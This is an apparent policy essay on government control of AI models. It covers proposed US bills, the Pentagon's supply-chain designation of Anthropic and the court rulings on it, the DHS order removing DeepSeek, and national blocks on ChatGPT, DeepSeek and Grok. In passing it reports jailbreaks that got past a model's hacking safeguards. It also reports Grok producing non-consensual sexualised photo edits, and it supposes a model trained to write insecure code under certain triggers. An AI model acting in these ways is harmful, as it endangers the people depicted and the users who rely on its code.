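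The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published on 19 November, seems to describe the same proposal. Officials could also require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, which would slow the development of future models. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule would fit the break-in at Hugging Face well, but it fits a jailbreak less well because the user intends the harm.

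A developer could use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies, to challenge a decision to block its model, unless the final text ruled that out. The 2018 export statute exempts most export-control decisions from that law, so any of the three proposals would probably give a developer a stronger position in court than Anthropic had in June.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to have the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

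### A safeguard fails three days after launch

Suppose a company launches a hosted model, and within three days a partner shows that a simple prompt gets past its safeguards against hacking. This is close to what happened to Fable 5.

In the EU, the European Commission would decide whether to withdraw a model. Its ordinary procedure would require it to wait at least 10 working days for the company's response. If it had notified Anthropic on Friday 12 June, that period alone would have lasted until 26 June, four days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. An evaluation would take longer. In December the Commission was still reading the replies to its October requests for information, which is a fair guide to its pace.

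The Commission could act faster in an emergency in two ways, but each has a weakness. It could urgently request that the company withdraw the model, and hear the company's side afterwards. It would have to show that the measure is necessary and appropriate, but not that the company broke the law. If the company refused, the Commission could only start the slower process of fining it. Alternatively, the Commission could order an interim ban, which is binding immediately. The company could challenge the ban in the EU's courts, but the ban would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

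To impose an interim ban, though, the Commission would need an apparent infringement, and a jailbreak isn't one by itself. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, not to build perfect safeguards. A company that had barely tested its model would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. Thousands of hours of outside testing, which Anthropic could point to, would be a good defence even if the model was dangerous.

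Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department's new regulator would make the decision. It could act even if the developer had not broken a safety standard, so it could concentrate on what the jailbreak lets people do. That is the right question, but Anthropic and the administration disagreed about it in June. An independent audit might help settle it, though probably not in time for an urgent decision.

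Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would already have approved the model, so it would have to admit within days that it had missed something, and officials may be slow to do that. But they would know the model and its safeguards well, and would not have to start from a partner's report. Prior approval would not reliably prevent the failure, since testing before launch did not prevent it with Fable 5.

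Evaluators working inside the company under the SAFE AI Act could probably test the jailbreak the same afternoon, without relying on the company's description of it. But most of the proposal's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from about July 2028, and until then the Commerce Department would have only the powers it used in June.

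## Bans on government use: Claude in the US military, DeepSeek in civilian agencies

A government can end its own use of a model without a special AI law because, like any other customer, it can refuse to buy. A procurement ban extends that refusal to many public bodies and usually their contractors.

The US government imposed two bans on its own use of AI models in 2026. In March the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude because the company would not lift two limits on how the military could use it. In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to remove models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Officials relied on the same 2018 law in both cases, although Anthropic was an American supplier with a top-secret clearance.

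### How a ban on buying reaches contractors

The law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces it to 2017, when Homeland Security barred agencies from using products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The act created a council of several agencies to look for risky suppliers. The council can recommend that agencies stop buying a product (exclusion) or take out what they already have (removal). The Director of National Intelligence then issues the order for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies and the Secretary of Defense for military systems. The first order, against the cybersecurity company Acronis, came only in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

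Agencies pass these orders on through a standard clause in their contracts. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that the clause bars a contractor from supplying a banned product or using one to carry out the contract, and requires it to check a government website for orders. Keeping an agency's own staff off a chatbot would do little to protect its documents if the consultancy writing its reports could paste them into the same chatbot.

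The clause is vague, though. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review complained that contractors could only guess what counts as prohibited "use". The clause surely covers software the consultancy uses to write the reports, but probably not software in its payroll department, because running the payroll is not part of the contract.

The act also contains a shortcut, § 4713, which lets the head of a department exclude a supplier from the department's own purchases. In urgent cases the department can skip some of the usual steps. The Pentagon used this section against Anthropic.

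### The two limits Anthropic would not lift

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov, which ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These prohibitions were only promises in a contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

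In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pentagon officials thought a supplier should have no say in how the military uses a lawful tool.

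Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger and indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government took four measures over the following week.

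| Measure | What it demanded | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others | A California court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military stops all commercial activity with Anthropic | The California court ruled it unlawful |
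| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors keep Anthropic out of national security systems | The California court set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors keep Anthropic out of the purchases this law covers | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

### What contractors had to stop doing

Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced Amazon to choose between its cloud contracts with the military and its stake in Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order. At a hearing that Lawfare covered, a government lawyer said the order was no longer part of the case. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the post as of late August.

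The formal designation under § 3252 is much narrower. It covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and command of forces. A contractor may not build Claude into such a system, or rely on it to a significant extent in work the contract requires. The rules exempt equipment that a contractor buys only incidentally. A company that sells the Pentagon targeting software built on Claude would have to replace the model, but its marketing department could presumably keep using Claude for brochures.

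The Pentagon's chief information officer broadened the ban on 5 March. In a memo, he gave the department's branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told them to write the restriction into every current and future contract with defence companies.

Many companies were unsure how far the measures reached, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about them. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The company had an incentive to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against the figures.

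Trade associations said their members had already used Claude to make products they were selling to the government. A company can replace the model inside a product, but code that Claude wrote a year ago is harder to remove because the company may not know which lines those are.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, can hear challenges under § 4713. It brought its other claims in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the two posts and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost everything.

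Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The timing of the four-page memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" helped to persuade her. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to its intelligence chief. He dated it 2 March, and two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

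The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger. At first Michael claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it can't access a model it has delivered to the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Claude Gov differed from Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off for every customer. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future update. Lin replied that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

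Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system. Lin took this to mean secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, though its order acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 against Anthropic.

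The majority relied on § 4713's definition of a supply-chain risk, which includes the risk that somebody will "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised under the contract (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor willing to enforce its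 usage terms a risk.

The majority's view has some merit, because an officer whose software refuses an instruction during an operation has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some things, so the majority's definition could cover all of them.

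The Pentagon also had the simpler option of buying from another company, as Lin accepted, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The designation mainly adds control over what other companies use. The government's lawyers argued that it needed this control because Anthropic could otherwise return as a subcontractor. This is the best argument for a designation, but Michael did not mention it in his memo. Lin also pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors.

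On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies can use it. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them goes well beyond what the ruling requires, but it may be cheaper than proving which employees used Claude for which contract.

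### The agencies that went on using Anthropic's models

Several agencies quickly cut off access to Claude. On the day of Trump's post, GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, announced its support for the president and removed Claude from the AI platform it runs for other agencies. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks to stop staff from reaching Anthropic's tools from the department's network. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it had further guidance.

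On 7 April Anthropic announced its Mythos model and Project Glasswing. Around that time, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

These reports don't prove that anybody broke the ban, because Lin's injunction of 26 March had freed agencies from Trump's order and the Pentagon was still within its 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. But an agency that is dropping a supplier doesn't normally start using that supplier's newest product. Lin noted that the government never explained why it would work this way with a company it considered an intolerable risk. In June, government agencies were also on the Commerce Department's list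 of institutions allowed to use Mythos 5 again. Officials seem to have objected to Anthropic's terms much more than to its models.

### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security published its notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October 2026 as document 2026-21447. The order, signed by Secretary Markwayne Mullin, dates from 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Unlike the Pentagon, Homeland Security used the 2018 act's ordinary route (41 U.S.C. §§ 1321–1328) and acted on a recommendation from the council.

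The order covers civilian agencies in the executive branch, such as the Treasury and the Department of Agriculture. It excludes their national security systems and the systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence. A law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems.

The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, and to remove DeepSeek from their lists of approved products and their online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove the products they already have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception. They must send the request to the cybersecurity agency CISA with a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical task. The order also encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and log unusual activity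 until the removal is complete.

Agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. The agencies may have received the order in July, but a small software company that sells to one of them probably did not. If it learned of the order from the public notice, it was too late to ask its customer to request an exception.

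Contractors' duties come mainly from the standard clause. If a contract contains it and the DeepSeek order applies, the contractor may not supply DeepSeek's products or use them in the work. Private use remains legal (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). The order is much milder in this respect than some foreign governments' blocks on DeepSeek's app.

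State governments had acted earlier. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one governor's order that bans DeepSeek's AI from state-issued devices and state wireless networks. A technician can enforce much of such a ban by blocking an app and a few internet addresses. Compliance with the federal order also depends on what other companies' products are made of, which is far harder to check.

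### A coding tool with DeepSeek inside

Suppose a company in Ohio downloads a model whose weights DeepSeek has published, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own examples, and runs the result in an American data centre. The company sells this as a coding assistant under its own brand. One customer is a contractor that maintains a benefits website for a civilian agency.

Whether the order covers the assistant depends on the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which the order doesn't define. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only products that send requests to DeepSeek's own service, so the assistant would be legal because it sends nothing to China. A broader reading would cover every product that runs DeepSeek's weights, including the assistant.

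The broadest reading covers anything made with DeepSeek's help. That includes an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers, and the benefits website, since the assistant wrote some of the site's code. Few officials would want to remove a working website for that reason, but the word "developed" allows it. Homeland Security probably meant the middle reading, because one of its stated worries is about the models themselves.

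The agency would have trouble detecting the assistant however it interpreted the ban. Monitoring network traffic would catch an employee who uses DeepSeek's own app, because the app sends data to China. The assistant's traffic goes to an American data centre and looks like that of any other online service. In this case the traffic doesn't cross the agency's network, because the contractor's programmers use the assistant in their own office.

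Asking the assistant which model it is would be unreliable, because the Ohio company can instruct it to give only the brand name and models sometimes misidentify their makers. Inspecting the model's files would be more reliable. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its basic design, such as the number and size of its layers and the way it splits text into fragments, so a specialist could compare these with DeepSeek's published models. But the files are on the Ohio company's servers, where neither the agency nor the contractor can see them. An agency could also compare the assistant's answers with DeepSeek's on many test questions. A close match would be grounds for suspicion, but it couldn't show whether the company had copied DeepSeek's weights or only trained its own model on DeepSeek's answers.

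In practice the agency has to ask the contractor, which then asks the Ohio company. The National Law Review recommended a "reasonable inquiry" of this kind after the Acronis order. It should work when the supplier is honest and knows the answer. But if the Ohio company rents its model from a reseller that switches between models to save money, it may not know which model it was using at a given time. The agency would need every company in the chain to record which models it uses and report any change.

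Homeland Security's main worry is that government data will reach China. The copies that are hardest to find don't pose that risk if they are hosted in America, but they could still have hidden flaws. If DeepSeek had trained a model to write insecure code in certain circumstances, a fine-tuned copy might do the same, and an agency that doesn't know it depends on DeepSeek won't test for that.

### Stated reasons, unstated reasons and stronger measures

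The order cites DeepSeek's servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to access private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts, and officials' questions could reveal sensitive programmes. The order also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reported that Homeland Security had not specified the threats behind its decision. That is a little unfair, although the published reasons describe possible harms rather than any known incident.

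Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and turning technology and trade into political issues. She promised that China would protect the rights of Chinese companies.

American officials had another grievance that the order does not mention. In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models by extracting billions of fragments of text from them. The order dates from six weeks earlier, so the advisory can't have prompted it, though officials may already have had the same suspicions. Commercial rivalry is another possible motive. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, notes that the ban became public a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model. But Mullin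 had issued the order in July, so the release could at most have influenced when Homeland Security published it.

The administration had considered a harsher step, but in June it put off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). The blacklist is probably the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. A ban on government purchases costs DeepSeek little by comparison, since few agencies are likely to have been paying for a Chinese chatbot.

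Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software. It would not stop anybody in the United States from downloading DeepSeek's models, because the list only controls what goes to a company. The Commerce Department has a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to stop Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans. A similar rule against DeepSeek could reach private businesses, including the one in Ohio, but officials would have to look for DeepSeek's models in products across the economy.

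## National blocks on chatbots: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The American order on DeepSeek does not cover private users, but several other governments have restricted a chatbot for the whole public. Italy did so with ChatGPT in 2023, Italy and South Korea with DeepSeek in 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia with Grok in January 2026. Journalists call all of these restrictions blocks, but different companies carried them out, using methods that leave different groups of people with access. OpenAI stopped serving users in Italy, app stores stopped offering DeepSeek's app, and internet companies in Malaysia stopped connecting customers to Grok.

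### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed information about users' conversations and subscribers' payments, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against the company. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI meant the service for people over 13, according to the Garante's later decision to fine the company (Garante Privacy, 2024).

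Italy's order provisionally stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. This had the same effect as a block, because a chatbot can't answer a question without processing it. IRIS Merlin, a publication on media law, explains that the order took effect when OpenAI received it, and that OpenAI itself then blocked users in Italy. The order didn't require Italian internet companies or anyone else to block a website.

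Geoblocking suited this order because the order, unlike the US one against Anthropic, did not depend on nationality. But anyone could get past a geoblock with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that passes a connection through a server in another country. Someone in Italy who used one might appear to OpenAI to be in Switzerland, so the company presumably went on processing some data from people in Italy without knowing it.

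In April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met its conditions by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, and ask users their age. Access returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. Some of the changes were weak. A child in Italy could still click a button to confirm that she was old enough, and OpenAI said it could delete false statements about a person but could not yet correct them.

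The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land reported, after the full reasoning came out in May, that the court ruled Italy had no authority to judge the company and did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. In cross-border cases, EU law gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base, and OpenAI had set up its base in Ireland before the Garante finished. This reasoning doesn't obviously undermine the 2023 order, because OpenAI had no European base when it was issued.

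### What the Italian ban did to programmers

The most detailed evidence on how a block affects users comes from David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia. They wrote two versions of their study, with very different results.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using a method called difference-in-differences:

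effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The subtraction is meant to remove anything that affected all three countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. It works only if, without the ban, Italians would have followed the same trend as Austrians and the French.

The economists' preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that other people can download. They looked separately at developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% of whom published a release on an average day. On Monday 3 and Tuesday 4 April, the first two working days of the ban, the Italians in this group became 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish one relative to the others, a drop of about half. The economists found no significant difference over the next three working days.

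The study's summary says that Italian developers' "output" fell by around 50%, a much broader claim than the result supports. Total actions on GitHub and two wider measures of coding work did not change significantly. Developers without a listed organisation showed no significant change on any measure. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. With that many measures, one can look significant by chance. The ban had no visible effect on activities that ChatGPT cannot help with, such as adding a member to a project, which counts in the study's favour.

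*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that version with a larger study. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italians were somewhat less likely to close an issue (mark a reported bug or task as finished), a drop that came mainly from experienced developers.

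Less experienced developers did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23%, and other programmers accepted more of the changes they proposed. The result for accepted changes is more reliable because it held up after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 often produced faulty code and beginners couldn't spot the faults. The economists acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

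Neither version of the study is strong evidence of what a block would do now. The economists couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, and in the later version they judged experience by the age of a GitHub account, a crude measure. Their data covered only a few days of activity on public projects. Italian programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology and wasn't affected by the geoblock, so the study measures only the effect of losing one early chatbot.

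In the first version, the economists also measured how people looked for ways around the ban. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without a ban. Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. These points measure search interest on Google's relative scale, not the share of all Italian searches.

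The evidence from Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers, is weaker. The number of people connecting in the ordinary way did not change significantly, but the number using "bridges", which are unlisted entry points to the network, rose by around 9%. The economists thought people chose bridges to make ChatGPT less likely to refuse them. This explanation is doubtful because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet company, not from the website, and in Italy the website did the blocking.

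A second study of the Italian ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. It limits its main analysis to the first week, because Italians who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN would make the ban's effect look smaller. VPN searches are a poor measure of VPN use, since one search can lead to weeks of access or to none. Nobody knows what share of ChatGPT's Italian users got around the ban, and there seem to be no comparable studies of the later blocks on DeepSeek and Grok.

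### DeepSeek and the app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The next day the app was missing from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, the same kind of order OpenAI had received.

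An app store can stop offering an app to accounts registered in a particular country. This prevents most people there from installing it, but the app stays on phones that already have it, and people with foreign store accounts can still download it. It also doesn't affect the website. People in Italy could at first still use DeepSeek in a browser, even though the order covered their data on the website as well as in the app. Other companies could also keep offering DeepSeek's open-weight models from their own servers.

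South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek pause its app while it fixed its privacy practices. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on 15 February 2025. The commission acknowledged that the pause did not affect existing users or the website. It gave people already using DeepSeek little protection beyond advice not to enter personal information.

The block did lead DeepSeek to change its practices. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company related to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April and revised its privacy policy for Korean users. The app returned to the app stores on 28 April, after about ten weeks.

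The Garante got no such agreement, and it doesn't seem to have announced an end to its order. Italy's competition authority, however, closed a separate case against DeepSeek around the start of 2026, after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers can be false.

### Grok and the internet companies

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It is available on its own website and app, and on Musk's social network X, where it has an account that replies to posts. Around the start of 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". About 2% of the people appeared to be minors (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

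Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images after the event, TechNode Global (2026) reported. On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed on 11 January.

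Trajano (2026) points out in *Grok* that both governments could move fast because they had blocked pornography and gambling sites for years. Indonesia used a 2020 ministerial regulation that lets it restrict platforms for failing to moderate prohibited content. On 15 January, the Philippines announced its own ban.

In Malaysia, internet companies blocked Grok through the domain name system (DNS), according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. When somebody types a web address, their device asks a DNS server for the matching numerical address. The internet company usually runs that server and can make it refuse to answer for particular sites. Users can get around this with a VPN or by switching their device to a different DNS server. Grok's account on X called the block "pretty lightweight", which is weak evidence coming from a chatbot but an accurate description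 of DNS blocking.

The account could reply because the restriction covered only Grok, not all of X, as Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026) reported. An internet provider can block Grok's website, but only X can easily remove one account while leaving the rest of the network running. So the block probably missed the place where Grok had been publishing the images that caused the scandal.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. In places where such images are illegal, X would also stop people from generating them through the account or through Grok inside X. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that people could avoid the new limits by using Grok's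 website or its separate image tool. This gap was nearly the opposite of the one in the Malaysian block.

Malaysia's regulator met X on 21 January and lifted its restriction on Grok two days later, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Indonesia began restoring access at the start of February. X had promised in writing to strengthen its technical safeguards and limit some features, and a ministry official warned that Indonesia could block Grok again if the company broke these commitments, ANTARA reported.

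Reuters tested the changes from the United States and Britain and reported the results in *Grok still produces sexualized images*, published by the Irish Examiner. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia had restored access. The Grok account on X had become much more restrictive, so most of the remaining problem was in the chatbot. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

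The reporters didn't test Grok from Malaysia or Indonesia, where X may have applied stricter limits. But their results are a good reason to doubt that a company's confirmation is enough for a regulator to lift a block.

### Workarounds and concessions

| Block | Who cut off access | Who could still use the chatbot | What the provider changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, about four weeks | OpenAI | People with a VPN | Privacy information, a way to object to training, an age question |
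| DeepSeek in Italy, no announced end | App stores | People with the app already installed, and at first anyone with a browser | Nothing agreed with the data protection authority |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, about ten weeks | DeepSeek, through the app stores | Existing users and anyone with a browser | An end to sending prompts to Volcano Engine, and a new privacy policy |
| Grok in Indonesia, about three weeks | Internet companies, presumably, on the ministry's instructions | People with a VPN | Limits on editing photographs, and written promises |
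| Grok in Malaysia, 12 days | Internet companies | People with a VPN or another DNS server, and probably X users | Limits on editing photographs, and further safeguards |

Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded in 2023 that such blocks are "often ineffective" because people easily get around them. Trajano worries that national bans could drive users to circumvent them or push harmful content into less regulated places. These objections are nearly decisive against a block meant to keep every determined user away from a chatbot. None of the five blocks came close to doing that, and the South Korean one wasn't intended to.

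Circumvention matters less when a block is meant to put pressure on the provider. The company still loses new users and people who won't bother with a VPN, and employers often forbid VPNs on work devices. It also has to explain to customers elsewhere why a government blocked it. The pressure worked well in Italy, where OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to meet the authority's conditions. The fine, by contrast, took more than a year and a half to arrive, and a court then annulled it. The changes also helped people who had never noticed the block.

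The evidence that blocks produce concessions is weaker for Grok. X announced its main restrictions three days after the Malaysian block, but by then Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, California's attorney general was starting one and the European Commission had criticised the company. Any of these might have mattered more to Musk than losing users in Malaysia. X's first restriction, the paywall of 9 January, came before any country had blocked Grok. Blocking failed more clearly with DeepSeek, which refused to accept Italian jurisdiction. A provider has no reason to negotiate if it doesn't mind losing a country's users.

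It also matters whom a government is trying to protect. An Italian who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT mainly risked her own data, but a Malaysian who used one to reach Grok could humiliate someone else by altering their photograph, and the people most eager to do that had the strongest reason to get past the block. A man in Canada could do the same to a Malaysian woman's photograph without being affected by the block at all. Only a change to Grok itself could protect her from both men, so Malaysia's regulator would have done better to test the new safeguards itself before lifting the block, which was its main means of pressure.

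## Anthropic's and OpenAI's exclusion of China, and the trade in relayed access

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve mainland China, and China's authorities also block ChatGPT. A government can order internet companies on its territory to block a chatbot, but a provider has to pick out the customers it wants to exclude from millions of accounts around the world. Many people in China use Claude anyway, through relays that make them look like customers somewhere else.

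### From a list of countries to a rule about owners

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which countries to serve. In June 2024, OpenAI's list of 188 supported countries and regions left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, according to *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024). Chinese developers could still call OpenAI's models through the API, which GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes as a back door to a service that China itself blocked. On 24 June, OpenAI told developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.AI, posted notices inviting developers to switch to their products, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

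At least one developer who received OpenAI's warning about traffic from unsupported regions wanted to comply but didn't know how, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. The developer used several API keys for different projects and couldn't tell which of them the traffic was using.

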